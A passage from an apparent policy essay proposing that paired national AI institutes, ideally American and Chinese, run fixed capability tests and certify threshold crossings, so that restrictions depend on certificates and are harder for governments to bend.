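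Automatic measures don't allow such a separation in time, so the work has to be divided between different people. The Report could continue to describe what AI can do and with how much confidence, while two or more national institutes ran a fixed test and certified whether a model had crossed a threshold. Any restriction would depend on the certificate, so a government that wanted to avoid the restriction would have to challenge the test instead of the Report. The institutes belong to governments and would come under pressure too. That pressure would be less effective if institutes in two countries with competing interests had to get the same result. The most useful pair would be an American and a Chinese institute, but China isn't in the existing network, so this would need a separate agreement.
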